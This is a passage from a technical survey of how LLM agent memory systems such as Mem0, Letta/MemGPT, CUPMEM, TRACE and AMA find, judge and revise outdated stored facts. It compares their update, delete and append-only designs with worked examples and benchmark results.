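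All the memory frameworks in the table ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the gap between Mem0's 8.3% and Gemini's 55.2% mostly reflects the underlying models rather than any harm from the memory frameworks. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o-mini by itself, which scored 8.7%. LightMem clearly beat that, Mem0 roughly matched it, and Zep and A-MEM did slightly worse. Even this comparison may favor the plain model, because the full history didn't fit in its context window, so Chao and colleagues cut some of the irrelevant sessions and always kept the two relevant ones.

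### Later results on propagated conflicts

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the 200 propagated scenarios with five agents. The first agent reads the old statement and leaves, the other four handle the remaining sessions, and the first then returns to answer the questions. With no special check for outdated memories, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 22.1%, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 70.3%.

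Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 46.0% on the same scenarios in the original test. Gemini 3 Flash is older and smaller, so it probably isn't better at this kind of reasoning, and differences in the test setup are a likelier explanation for its higher score. Xiong and colleagues used a different model to grade the answers, and they retrieved at most 30 items for each answer, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had to read the whole history. The scores differed most on premise resistance, at 66.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The near-zero premise scores in the original table may therefore be largely due to how Chao and colleagues ran the test.

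None of these models is among the best of late 2026, so their scores are better evidence of which conflicts are hard to detect than of how often the best current assistants miss them.

### Failing to find and failing to judge

LightMem had the best score of the four existing frameworks, and Chao and colleagues looked inside it to see where conflicts got lost. When a new statement arrived, the three entries that LightMem recalled included the old one in 60.5% of cases. The model judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update. Multiplying the two gives the share of conflicts that got through both steps:

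0.605 × 0.033 ≈ 0.02

So out of 100 conflicts, the search missed about 40, the model passed over about 58, and 2 led to an update.

A better search alone would probably have helped LightMem very little. If the search had found every old entry and the model had recognized conflicts at the same rate as before, LightMem would have caught about 3 conflicts in 100, compared with about 60 if it had kept the same search but judged every entry it found correctly. These estimates are rough, since the entries that the search missed may also be the hardest to judge.

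GPT-4o-mini was the judge here, and a stronger model would surely do better. But even GPT-4o-mini recognized 30% of same-attribute conflicts and 9.5% of propagated ones when asked directly about the old state. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that the wording of the question matters. "Does the user still cycle to work?" draws attention to the commute, whereas in a general request to check whether a new message affects an old entry, "cycles to work" and "has a leg cast" look like unrelated facts.

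Models can also fail to recognize which entry an explicit update replaces. Murshed showed GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four most similar stored ones and asked which, if any, described the same fact. When the store already held an earlier version, it was among the four candidates 97.0% of the time with full names and 86.1% with short forms. Yet the model left 27.6% of facts split across several entries with full names and 52.4% with short forms. Its errors were mostly missed matches, and it rarely confused one fact with another. Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, so these results are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what models can do.

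A conflict that remains after both steps affects the answers. LightMem retrieved the new statement among its top 20 memories for 77.5% of recognition and premise questions. Even then, it failed 56.1% of the recognition questions and 99.0% of the premise questions. In the Seattle scenario, it correctly answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

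### CUPMEM: searching where a change might matter

CUPMEM tries to repair both steps at write time. It uses a fixed schema of 33 slots in ten domains, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport". Some slots normally hold one value, like the current commute, and others can hold several, like physical limitations. When a user reports a broken leg, the system goes through these steps:

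1. A model picks out the parts of the session that bear on the user's current state and assigns each to a slot. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.
2. The system updates that slot by adding an entry, refining or replacing an old one, or doing nothing.
3. A model predicts which other parts of the schema the change could affect. An injury could affect routine and transport, so the system collects the entries there, including "cycles to work every day". It also collects entries from the domain that the message directly concerns, and a limited number from the rest of the store.
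4. A model gives each collected entry a verdict of keep, stale, replace or unknown. Stale entries move to an archive. Unknown means that the old value is no longer safe to rely on but the system doesn't have a new one.
5. When a question arrives, the system works out what it takes for granted and checks that against the verdicts. The answering model receives active entries as current facts and stale ones only as history.

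Similarity search and Engram's ladder lack the third step, in which the model uses common sense to decide where to look before it checks whether anything there is wrong. "Unknown" is also a sensible verdict for the commute, since nobody has said how the user will get to work with a broken leg.

None of the verdicts means "this was never true". If the user says they never had the penicillin allergy, "stale" would archive it as something that used to be true. STALE contains no corrections, so this gap didn't affect CUPMEM's score.

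GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% alone and 68.0% with CUPMEM. CUPMEM was the only system in the table that did about as well on propagated conflicts as on same-attribute ones. It was weakest on unprompted use, the most realistic measure, where it scored 32% and 43%, compared with 71% and 55% for plain Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The small model may partly explain that. Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 of the propagated scenarios, and it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on unprompted use. But it used about two million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as a system with no special check, and one scenario failed because it exceeded the context window.

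This rerun matters because Chao and colleagues designed both the method and the test. They say that they built CUPMEM's schema without using the benchmark's scenarios or its list of attributes, and that they finalized it before testing. Even so, the method and the test have the same structure. The prompt that generated the propagated conflicts gives "health -> routine" as an example of a dependency, and CUPMEM's third step looks for just such dependencies between broad areas of a person's life. Other researchers did the rerun with another model, but they used the same scenarios, so it doesn't show how well the schema would work for facts that fit none of its slots. An agent that looks after a codebase, for instance, would need a completely different set of slots.

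STALE also can't detect a system that treats too many entries as outdated. The old statement is no longer true in any of the 400 scenarios, so "that may no longer be true" is always a good answer to a recognition question. A system that treated every entry as outdated would do well on recognition and premise resistance but struggle with unprompted use, because it would have no entries left to rely on. CUPMEM's original scores roughly fit this pattern. The 75% in the rerun is evidence against this explanation, but a proper test would need old entries that are still true.

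### Searching without a fixed schema

Xiong and colleagues' method, TRACE, looks for propagated conflicts without assigning entries to slots. It runs when an agent returns to a task that others have continued. For each older memory, a model scans later events in small batches and flags any that might undermine it. A second call then examines each flagged pair of memory and event.

In one scenario, a user says they are always asleep by 10:30 p.m. and later describes an evening shift at a bookstore that gets them home after midnight. The user's landlord offers lower rent if the user locks a gate at 10:15 every night. TRACE connected the shift with the bedtime and advised against the deal, while the version without the check discussed whether it was safe to go outside at night.

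Over 200 scenarios with Qwen, the scan found 5,610 candidate pairs, and the second call accepted 385 of them. Removing this search for implicit conflicts cut the overall score from 52.3% to 26.5%. On the shared set of 60 scenarios, TRACE used about a quarter of CUPMEM's tokens but scored much lower, at 58.9%. TRACE also missed some conflicts even when it had both statements. For example, it kept a user's preference for familiar places active after the user described exploring new neighborhoods without a plan.

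A system can also find affected entries by following recorded links. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, rank stored entries by embedding similarity, shared words and matching slots, and a model then decides whether the new evidence replaces any of them. The software then follows links from each replaced entry to anything that depended on it. Their 100 test cases include entries that are still true, including one that closely resembles the outdated entry but doesn't depend on it, which a system that retired every similar entry would wrongly retire.

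Without the link-following step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test also made the search easy, because each case had only six stored memories and the model could examine all of them. The benchmark supplied the links as well, so the system never had to identify which entries depended on which.

Links like these serve the same purpose as the reasons in Doyle's program. They wouldn't lead the system from the user's broken leg to the older entry about commuting by bicycle, because the system never derived that entry from one about the user's legs.

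## Overwriting and deleting entries as new facts arrive

After a system finds the entry "lives in Tokyo" and judges that it conflicts with the new fact "moved to Osaka", it must decide what to do with the old entry. One approach is to rewrite or delete it immediately. This keeps the store small and stops contradictions from building up, but a wrong decision can destroy the store's only copy of some information. In 2025, Mem0 made these decisions with a separate model call after each exchange. Letta's agents make them during the conversation, using tools that edit their own notes.

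### Mem0's update step in 2025

A year after Chhikara and colleagues published the design in April 2025, Mem0 replaced it with software that only adds entries. A review of Mem0's code in May 2026 found the old update prompt still there but unused. Several later systems have kept similar operations, though, and have some of the same problems.

Each time a user and an assistant exchanged messages, Mem0 went through three steps:

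1. A model read the new messages, the ten before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and wrote out any facts worth keeping. Another process refreshed the summary from time to time, so that users didn't have to wait for it.
2. For each fact, an embedding search returned the ten most similar entries.
3. The model read the fact beside those entries and chose one of four operations.

| Operation | When the model should choose it | What the published algorithm does |
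|---|---|---|
| ADD | Nothing similar is in the store | Stores the fact as a new entry |
| UPDATE | The fact adds to an existing entry | Replaces the entry with the fact, if the fact contains more information |
| DELETE | The fact contradicts an entry | Removes the entry |
| NOOP | The fact is already known or irrelevant | Nothing |

The DELETE operation has an odd gap. It takes the old entry m out of the store M, but it never puts the new fact f in:

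M′ = M \ {m}

To record that someone has moved, the software would need to remove the old entry m from the memory set M and add the new fact f, giving (M \ {m}) ∪ {f}. DELETE only removes the old entry. In the AGM theory of belief revision, this is a contraction without the expansion that should follow, so the result violates the Success postulate, which requires the revised set to contain the new fact.

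UPDATE replaces m with f only if f contains more information than m. "Lives in Osaka" contains no more information than "lives in Tokyo", so if the model chose UPDATE for the move, the old address would stay. The algorithm also doesn't define how to measure information.

The real software may have behaved better than this, because a model can pair a DELETE with an ADD. An untrained model did so in *Memory-R1* (2025), which tests a memory manager with the same kinds of operations.

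### Three messages through Mem0

Suppose Mem0 starts with the four entries from the earlier example and follows the published algorithm exactly. The search returns all four, since there are fewer than ten, so any mistakes come from the later steps. Suppose also that the model splits the message about the allergy into two facts: the user isn't allergic to penicillin, and the brother is.

| Message | Operations | Store afterwards |
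|---|---|---|
| (start) | | lives in Tokyo; cycles to work every day; allergic to penicillin; a Tokyo cycling commuter |
| n1: moved to Osaka | DELETE "lives in Tokyo" | cycles to work every day; allergic to penicillin; a Tokyo cycling commuter |
| n2: broke a leg yesterday | ADD | cycles to work every day; allergic to penicillin; a Tokyo cycling commuter; broke a leg |
| n3: the allergy is my brother's, I misspoke | DELETE "allergic to penicillin", then ADD | cycles to work every day; a Tokyo cycling commuter; broke a leg; brother is allergic to penicillin |

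The store now contains nothing about Osaka, and its only information about where the user lives is an outdated summary. If the model had paired the first DELETE with an ADD, the store would also contain "lives in Osaka", but the summary would still contradict it.

DELETE works better for the allergy, because a false entry has no history worth keeping. But DELETE removes only one entry for each fact, so any duplicates would remain.

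None of Mem0's operations fit the broken leg, because none could suspend an entry. ADD would leave the cycling entry looking current. If the model did infer that the user can't be cycling, the algorithm would delete that entry, even though the user may well cycle again, and it wouldn't record the injury.

Chhikara and colleagues also tested a variant that adds a graph. When a new relation arrives, the software looks for existing nodes that closely match its two ends, creates any that are missing, and searches for relations that might conflict with it. The software marks any relations that a model classifies as obsolete as invalid, but keeps them so it can still answer questions about the past. After the move, the user's node would have a valid link to Osaka and an invalid one to Tokyo. This preserves the old address, but the software would mark the penicillin allergy the same way, even though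 it was never true.

### What the headline result measured

Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations between pairs of people, and had a language model grade the answers. Mem0 got 66.9% right, compared with 52.9% for ChatGPT's memory feature. This 26% relative improvement was their main result. Mem0's graph variant got 68.4%.

A model that read the whole conversation did better than any of these, at 72.9%, but Mem0 was cheaper and faster. It supplied about 1,800 tokens of memories per question instead of 26,000, and 95% of its answers took less than 1.5 seconds, compared with about 17 seconds for the full conversation.

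About half of Mem0's lead over ChatGPT came from the 321 questions about time, out of 1,540 in total. ChatGPT got only 21.7% of the time questions right because it had left the dates out of most of its memories, while Mem0 got 55.5%. This shows the value of storing dates, but it is weak evidence of how well Mem0 resolved contradictions.

LoCoMo has no category of questions about facts that changed. Its questions test whether a system can find a single statement, combine several, work out when something happened or draw on general knowledge. It also has a category of unanswerable questions, which Chhikara and colleagues left out. They also instructed the answering model to prefer the most recent memory if two contradicted each other, so an outdated entry that Mem0 had failed to delete wouldn't necessarily have led to a wrong answer.

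Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AMA*, provide good evidence that LoCoMo does little to test contradictions. In their memory system, a component called the Refresher updates or deletes conflicting entries. Removing it lowered the LoCoMo score only slightly, from 77.4% to 77.1%, but on LongMemEval's 78 questions about updated information, the score fell from 89.7% to 56.8%. In their tests, Mem0 scored 65.4% on those questions, compared with 76.9% for the same model reading the full history.

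*AtomMem* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that learns to manage its own memory. Removing the agent's delete operation made little difference because the test mostly required accumulating facts that didn't conflict. Updating and deleting mattered more when the number of entries was limited.

### Agents that edit their own notes

In Mem0, a separate process managed the memory. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gave that job to the agent that talks to the user. MemGPT moves text between the context window and storage outside it, an idea borrowed from operating systems, which move data between a computer's main memory and its disk.

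Part of the window is a fixed-size block called the working context, where the agent keeps key facts about the user and its own persona. Another part holds recent messages. When the window is nearly full, for example at 70%, the software warns the agent, which can then save anything important. If the window fills up, the software removes a batch of messages and writes a new summary from them and the previous summary. The full messages stay in "recall storage" indefinitely. The agent can also save text of any length to a searchable archive.

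MemGPT has no separate step that compares new facts with old ones, so the agent has to notice a conflict and call a function to edit its working context, and nothing forces it to do so. One big advantage is that the agent always sees its working context, so it doesn't need a similarity search to connect news of a broken leg with a stored note that the user "cycles to work every day".

Packer and colleagues gave one example of a MemGPT agent updating a stored fact, but they didn't measure how reliably it does this. Their main test of conversational memory tested recall instead, with questions about details from earlier sessions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 93.4% of these questions correctly with MemGPT and 35.3% when it had only a summary of those sessions.

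Letta developed this design into memory blocks. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* recommends one block for facts about the user and another for the agent's persona. The prompt shows the agent how full each block is, such as 84 of 5,000 characters. Letta's *Base tools* lists the functions for editing blocks and using the archive:

| Tool | What it does | Risk when facts conflict |
|---|---|---|
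| `memory_insert` | Adds text at a chosen line of a block | The old line stays |
| `memory_replace` | Replaces an exact piece of text | Other wordings of the same fact stay |
| `memory_rethink` | Rewrites the whole block | Unrelated facts can disappear |
| `archival_memory_insert` | Adds a passage to the archive | The agent has no tool to edit it later |
| `archival_memory_search` | Searches the archive | It can return outdated passages |
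| `conversation_search` | Searches past messages | It can return a statement without its later correction |

Older tools called `core_memory_append` and `core_memory_replace` still work, but Letta has deprecated them.

Letta now turns on a newer system, MemFS, by default for new agents. Letta's *MemFS* describes it as a folder of Markdown files in Git, the software programmers use to track changes to code. Letta loads some of these files into every prompt, as it does with blocks, and says it saves every edit as a new version. Agents on a Docker server can't use MemFS.

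### The same messages in Letta

Suppose that a Letta agent keeps the first three entries in a block about the user and has saved the summary, "a Tokyo cycling commuter", to its archive. A careful agent could use `memory_replace` for each message:

| Message | Block afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | Lives in Tokyo. Cycles to work every day. Allergic to penicillin. |
| n1: moved to Osaka | Lives in Osaka since May, previously in Tokyo. Cycles to work every day. Allergic to penicillin. |
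| n2: broke a leg yesterday | Lives in Osaka since May, previously in Tokyo. Used to cycle to work every day, but broke a leg in June. Allergic to penicillin. |
| n3: the allergy is my brother's, I misspoke | Lives in Osaka since May, previously in Tokyo. Used to cycle to work every day, but broke a leg in June. Not allergic to penicillin (the user misspoke; the brother is). |

This is close to ideal. The agent can write any text, so it can treat the move as a change, the allergy as a correction and the cycling as uncertain. A careless agent might instead call `memory_insert` three times, which would leave both versions of each conflicting fact in the block.

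Even the careful agent leaves "a Tokyo cycling commuter" in the archive. Letta's *Archival memory* calls archived passages "agent-immutable", meaning agents can't easily change or delete them, although developers can. If the user later asks for weekend cycling routes, the agent may search the archive and find the old summary. Its prompt then contains Osaka in one place and Tokyo in another.

The agent could archive a note saying that the user has left Tokyo, but a later search might return the summary without the note. Letta recommends keeping information that changes often in blocks. That helps with information like a project's status, but it's hard to predict which personal facts will change, and the user's home city may have seemed permanent in January.

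Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents* says that the service also stores all the original messages and that agents can retrieve old ones after they leave the context window. This is useful if the agent needs to check what the user actually said. But a search for "penicillin" might find the user's original claim and miss the correction ("the allergy is my brother's, I misspoke"), which never mentions the drug.

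An old fact can also persist in MemGPT's running summary of removed messages. The software builds each new summary partly from the previous one, so "lives in Tokyo" could pass from summary to summary even after the agent has corrected its working context.

### Several agents editing one block

Letta lets several agents share a block, which makes overwriting riskier. Suppose a shared block reads "Lives in Tokyo. Allergic to penicillin." One agent learns that the user has moved to Osaka, another learns that the user isn't allergic to penicillin, and both rewrite the block with `memory_rethink`. The first writes "Lives in Osaka. Allergic to penicillin." The second started from the old text, so it writes "Lives in Tokyo. Not allergic to penicillin." If the second agent finishes last, its version replaces the first agent's and restores the old address.

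Letta's *Shared memory* warns that simultaneous rewrites can lose updates. `memory_replace` is safer because agents can each change a different sentence, and an edit fails if another agent has already changed the text it was meant to replace. Letta lists only `memory_insert` as fully safe, but that tool can't remove an outdated fact.

The recommended solution is to make one agent responsible for major edits and have the others only insert text. Contradictions then stay in the block until the responsible agent deals with them. Developers can also make a block read-only, but only for all agents at once.

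### How edits go wrong

Overwriting does most of its damage by removing facts that didn't need to change. If a model replaces the entry "lives in Tokyo with two cats, works night shifts" with "lives in Osaka", it deletes the facts about the cats and the night shifts. Rewriting an entire block is riskier, because the model has to reproduce every fact that should be kept. A character limit adds to the problem, since an agent has to cut something from a full block before it can add anything.

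*MemSkill* (2026) tries to prevent this through its starting instructions for updates. The model must merge new details into the best-matching entry and keep any old details that still hold. It can delete an entry only if the evidence is explicit, and should do nothing if it's uncertain.

Deleting a fact that used to be true can also leave the system unable to answer questions about the past. If a user later asked which neighborhood they lived in when they bought their bicycle, Mem0 would no longer have the Tokyo entry.

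A model can also change an entry incorrectly because it treats compatible facts as contradictory. In an example from *Memory-R1*, Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. The untrained model treated Scout as a replacement for Buddy, so it deleted the entry about Buddy and added one about Scout. After training, it updated the original entry to show that Andrew had adopted Buddy and later Scout.

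The trained model's entry is correct, but it makes future edits harder. If Andrew gives Scout away, the system would have to change half of the sentence without damaging the rest. A separate entry for each dog would avoid this.

Letta's `memory_replace` guards against editing the wrong text by returning an error if the words to replace appear more than once in the block. For example, if the block says that both the user and their brother are "allergic to penicillin", an agent replacing that phrase has to specify which instance it means. This check doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood whom the message is about.

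Sometimes an agent makes no edit. In *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, a thread on Letta's forum, a user complains that the default prompt for Letta's background memory agents often makes them "kind of lazy". The suggested replacement prompts tell agents not to leave contradictory information in memory and not to skip updates because little seemed to happen. The thread includes no test of these prompts. *AtomMem* measured a similar habit. Early in training, its agent mostly read from memory and neglected to maintain it, but it made far more updates and deletions as training progressed.

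Training can only teach a model to handle conflicts that affect its reward. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) train a model on LoCoMo to manage memories, rewarding it for correct answers and penalizing it if the store gets too large. If no question is about where somebody used to live, keeping the old address earns no reward. They also point out that an early mistake can affect every later session. A wrong answer may come from the latest edit, an error inherited from an earlier session, or a later update that overwrote something useful.

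### AMA's rules for safer edits

Huang and colleagues' AMA limits how much an edit can change. When a message arrives, one model retrieves related memories and another, called the Judge, checks them for conflicts. If it finds any, the Refresher follows these rules:

- Edit only entries about the same person, thing or event as the new message.
- Change only the attributes that conflict, and preserve everything else.
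- Delete an entry only if the user asks for its removal or says that it's no longer valid.
- If the situation is ambiguous, change nothing.

With these rules, "lives in Tokyo with two cats, works night shifts" would become "lives in Osaka with two cats, works night shifts". AMA also tries to store each fact separately, so an update should put less unrelated text at risk of damage.

The rules preserve the rest of an entry but not the old value of the attribute that changes. AMA would still replace Tokyo with Osaka unless the model included the old address. The paper also describes an exception, not found in the prompt, that deletes a conflicting entry older than a maximum age. This could erase a long-standing fact that a user might ask about later.

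The Refresher can also edit AMA's record of the original messages. This seems unwise because if the system changes "I live in Tokyo" to "I live in Osaka" in a message from January, nobody can use that message to check whether the edit was right.

Caution also makes AMA more likely to leave implicit conflicts unresolved. The Judge's prompt tells it not to infer "current conditions" that nobody has stated, so it probably wouldn't conclude that a user with a broken leg has stopped cycling. Even if it did, the Refresher might treat the case as ambiguous and leave the entry alone. The rules that help AMA avoid destroying true entries therefore also make it more likely to keep outdated ones.

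### How the two designs answer the five questions

| Question | Mem0 in 2025 | Letta's blocks and archive |
|---|---|---|
| Does it find the old entry? | Only if it is among the ten most similar | In a block, the agent can always see it; in the archive, the agent has to search |
| Does it judge the kind of conflict? | No, DELETE treats changes and corrections the same way | Only if the agent makes the distinction in its own words |
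| Does it produce one current value? | Only if the model adds the new fact after deleting the old one | It can in a block, but the archive may still contradict it |
| Does it revise derived entries? | Only if the model spots the conflict in a summary directly | Only in blocks, because agents can't edit archived summaries |
| Can someone undo the change? | The published algorithm keeps no copy of a deleted entry | Past messages help, and MemFS keeps earlier versions |

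Letta's blocks come closer to reconciling beliefs, as long as the agent edits them carefully. The archive only adds newer entries beside older ones, so the same agent can have a consistent block and a contradictory archive.

Neither design records which summaries depend on which facts, so mistakes are also harder to undo. By May 2026, Mem0's code kept a history of the operations on each entry, so a developer could find the text of a deleted address. But if a model had also rewritten a summary because of the move, that history wouldn't necessarily connect the two edits. MemFS can restore an earlier version of a whole file, but if the agent has since corrected the false penicillin allergy in the same file, restoring that version to recover the old address would also bring back the allergy.

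## Keeping every entry and leaving the choice to retrieval

In April 2026, Mem0 stopped having a model update or delete memories when new facts arrive. New facts now go into the store beside the old ones, and the search that runs when someone asks a question has to bring up the right one. After the user's move to Osaka, "lives in Tokyo" stays where it was, looking just as current as before. (Mem0's cleanup feature, *Dream*, can later mark such entries as replaced.)

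### What Mem0 changed

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives three reasons for dropping the old update step. Overwriting an entry sometimes erased important details, deleting one sometimes removed information that mattered later, and comparing new facts with old ones was slow. Without that step, extracting memories takes about half as long.

The company's example is a user who lives in New York and moves to San Francisco six months later. A system that overwrites the old city retains only the current one, while a system that keeps both can also infer that "your old neighborhood" means New York.

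A review of Mem0's open-source code from May 2026 describes how the software now adds memories:

1. It gathers recent messages and searches for similar memories already in the store.
2. One model call reads all of this and writes new memories, based on what both the user and the assistant said. The model can link a new memory to related old ones but can't change them.
3. The software computes a hash of each new memory, which is a short code derived from its exact text, and skips any memory whose hash it already has.
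4. It saves the rest. It also picks out entities, such as names and quoted phrases, and links each one to the memories that mention it.

The hash check removes only exact duplicates, so "lives in Osaka" and "the user lives in Osaka" can both get in.

The second step misses an opportunity to resolve contradictions, because the model may well have "lives in Tokyo" in its context when it writes "moved to Osaka", but it can only add entries. The old update prompt is still in the repository but is unused. Developers can still update or delete a memory with an explicit call, so an application that has a record of the user's move could correct or remove the Tokyo entry itself.

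### How the search should find the current fact

The redesigned search combines scores for similarity of meaning, matching keywords and matching entities. According to Mem0's migration guide, this ranks current information higher. However, none of the three scores depends on a memory's date.

Keyword matching could even favor the wrong address. Mem0 now treats different forms of a verb as the same word, so "where does the user live?" matches "lives in Tokyo" better than "moved to Osaka". The entity links don't help, because the question names no city. By September 2026, Mem0's package page also listed time-aware ranking, which should pick the fact with the right date for questions about the past, present or future, provided the stored dates are accurate.

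Ranking matters less when a search returns many memories. Mem0's benchmark runs retrieved up to 200 per question. The stores in Behnam and Wang's replay averaged 291 entries, so a search that size would return about two-thirds of an average store, almost certainly including the new address. The sample application on Mem0's package page retrieves only three memories, so "lives in Tokyo", "a Tokyo cycling commuter" and one other old entry could easily take all three places and leave out Osaka.

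A model that receives both the old and current versions of a fact often picks the wrong one. In one of Murshed's tests, the current statement was always ranked first. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the older versions were absent, but only 32.7% when they followed the current statement. Printing the year beside each statement raised accuracy with the older versions present to 98.3%.

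However, the two open-source releases of Mem0 that Murshed tested return only the dates when the store created and updated a memory, not the date when the fact became true. Creation dates would often be good enough for a live conversation, but not for an uploaded document such as the old CV.

### Two benchmarks that want different answers

Mem0 tested the new design on LongMemEval and BEAM, which both include questions about conflicting information but don't reward the same behavior.

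*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its questions on simulated chat histories. The 78 knowledge-update questions are about something in the user's life that has changed. A model playing the user mentions the relevant facts only in passing, for example by saying that it has a new car while asking for help with car insurance. People checked and edited these conversations, and software then mixed them with unrelated sessions until the history reached about 115,000 tokens.

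The correct answer is always the updated value, but Wu and colleagues' grading prompt also accepts a response that includes earlier information, as long as it gives the updated value as its answer. "You used to live in Tokyo, but now you live in Osaka" would pass, so the test doesn't penalize a system for keeping the old address.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark with 100 generated conversations of between 128,000 and 10 million tokens, and 2,000 questions that test ten abilities. Its knowledge-update questions resemble LongMemEval's. In one example, a property investor has $50,000 to invest and later has $60,000, and the correct answer to a question about their capital is $60,000. But another question asks what amount the investor said they had set aside. The correct answer is $50,000, so a system that had overwritten the first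 figure would get it wrong.

BEAM's contradiction-resolution questions have no correct value. The same investor says they have never been to a real estate webinar, but also mentions attending one about rental property in Turkey. Asked whether they have ever attended one, the assistant should do four things:

- say that the user has given contradictory information
- mention the first claim
- mention the second claim
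- ask which one is correct

Each part earns credit separately, so an answer that repeats both claims without noticing the contradiction could score half.

A newest-wins system can't answer these questions well, because it has thrown away one of the two claims. A store that keeps everything still has both, so this is where appending ought to help most. Mem0's own scores, in percent, show otherwise:

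| Test | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, knowledge update | 79.5 | 93.6 |
| BEAM, knowledge update, 1 million tokens | not reported | 65.0 |
| BEAM, knowledge update, 10 million tokens | not reported | 75.0 |
| BEAM, contradiction resolution, 1 million tokens | not reported | 35.7 |
| BEAM, contradiction resolution, 10 million tokens | not reported | 32.5 |

At 1 million tokens, contradiction resolution was the lowest of Mem0's ten BEAM scores. The store may contain both claims about the webinar, but the search still has to return both, and the model has to notice that they can't both be true. (The higher knowledge-update score on the longer conversations may be chance. BEAM has 200 questions per ability, spread over four conversation lengths.)

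Tavakoli and colleagues also found contradictions the hardest. In their main comparison, no method scored above 6% on them at any length. That comparison used models such as GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Mem0's higher score may be due more to the model that wrote the answers than to Mem0's memory.

An outside test was much less favorable to Mem0. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a paper about a competing memory system, reports that Mem0 correctly answered 5 of 70 BEAM contradiction questions and 34 of 70 knowledge-update questions. It graded answers as either right or wrong, with no partial credit, which probably explains some of the gap.

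### Why the gain isn't all from appending

Accuracy on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions improved from 79.5% to 93.6%, but there are only 78 such questions, so the gain is 11 more correct answers (73 instead of 62).

Those 11 answers can't be credited to appending, because Mem0 also rebuilt the search and began storing what the assistant says at the same time. The scores come from Mem0's managed platform, which has proprietary optimizations that the open-source software lacks. Mem0 tells open-source users to expect similar gains but not the same numbers.

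The other LongMemEval categories give some idea of what helped. The largest gain, from 46.4% to 98.2%, was on questions about things the assistant had said, which the old algorithm often ignored. Temporal questions rose from 51.1% to 97.0%. Keeping old entries may well have helped there, since a system can't use a deleted memory to work out when something happened. Knowledge update improved less than any other category except recall of what the user had said in a single session, where the old algorithm already scored 94.3%.

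Murshed's comparison of two open-source releases comes closer to isolating the change. Version 0.1.118 of Mem0 updates and deletes memories, while version 2.0.11 only adds them. Murshed first gave each release two statements about the cyclist Peter Sagan, naming his old team and then his new one. The older release kept only a memory with the new team. The newer release kept both memories and ranked the one with the old team first.

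Murshed then ran both releases on 150 facts that had changed, using Qwen2.5-14B to manage the memories and answer the questions:

| | 0.1.118 (updates and deletes) | 2.0.11 (only adds) |
|---|---|---|
| Memories stored from 329 statements | 238 | 857 |
| Searches whose top five results had both current and outdated values | 59.3% | 94.7% |
| Correct answers, full names | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Correct answers, later statements using short names | 50.0% | 58.0% |

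The add-only release did worse in one condition and better in the other. This test shows no sign of a large gain from appending, but dropping the update step didn't severely hurt performance either.

One reason is that the old update step often failed. Murshed tested this by discarding all but the oldest memory about each person or organization, so a system could answer correctly only if it had already removed the outdated value. The older release answered 35.3% of questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for the add-only one, so it had removed the outdated value for only about a third of the facts.

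A stronger model did much better at the same job. When Murshed adjusted the extraction prompt and had GLM-4.6 manage the memories in the older release, only 2.7% of searches returned both current and outdated values, and 80.7% of answers were correct. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-14B got 67.3% of answers correct. Mem0's complaint that updates destroy information was fair for the models it had used, but the complaint becomes less persuasive as models get better at updating.

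### Deciding once or at every reading

The best argument for appending is that a wrong judgment doesn't delete any memories. If a system mistakenly treats a second dog as a replacement for the first, an add-only store still keeps the entries for both.

ChatGPT compressed its memories instead of keeping every entry when Wu and colleagues tested it by hand in August 2024. It usually recorded a fact soon after the user mentioned it, but often lost part of it later during compression. Running on GPT-4o, it answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o could read the conversations directly.

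Even systems that update stored facts can benefit from updating them less often. A separate memory system, also called *AtomMem*, did better on LoCoMo when it changed a stored fact only in response to a logical conflict than when it rewrote the fact every time new information about the same item changed or extended it.

When a store keeps everything, developers can also improve it without having to recover lost facts. Murshed took the memories each release retrieved, grouped them by the person or organization they were about, and kept only the newest in each group. With full names, this raised the add-only release's score from 62.7% to 99.3%, but the older release's only from 72.0% to 90.0%. The newest statement was always correct in this test, so real conversations would be harder.

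The main argument against appending is that the system never finishes resolving the conflict. It has to choose between Tokyo and Osaka again for every question about the user's home, usually while the user is waiting, and choosing correctly once doesn't help it the next time.

This doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong answers. If a system chooses the right address 90% of the time and chooses only once, at write time, one user in ten always gets the wrong city. If it chooses again for every question, each user gets the wrong city about one time in ten. The total number of mistakes is the same, but mistakes made at retrieval are easier to fix because the store still has the right address.

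Write time is the better moment to handle most plain changes and corrections, as long as the system keeps the old text. The system then has the conversation itself, including remarks like "I misspoke", and can spend longer on the decision if it works in the background. At read time, it has the user's current request and may have information that arrived after the conflict arose, but it can use only the entries that the search returned.

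Results from other systems also suggest that the choice should not be left entirely to retrieval. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary retrieval systems gave outdated values 15% to 40% of the time across four benchmarks when they had to answer. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends memory that overwrites its contents for tasks that depend on addresses, schedules or software settings, because these often change.

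An add-only store also keeps growing. Mem0's migration guide suggests expiration dates or periodic cleanup for developers who need to limit its size. An expiration date works for a hotel booking but is hard to set for a home address, because nobody knows in advance when the user will move.

### The three messages in an add-only store

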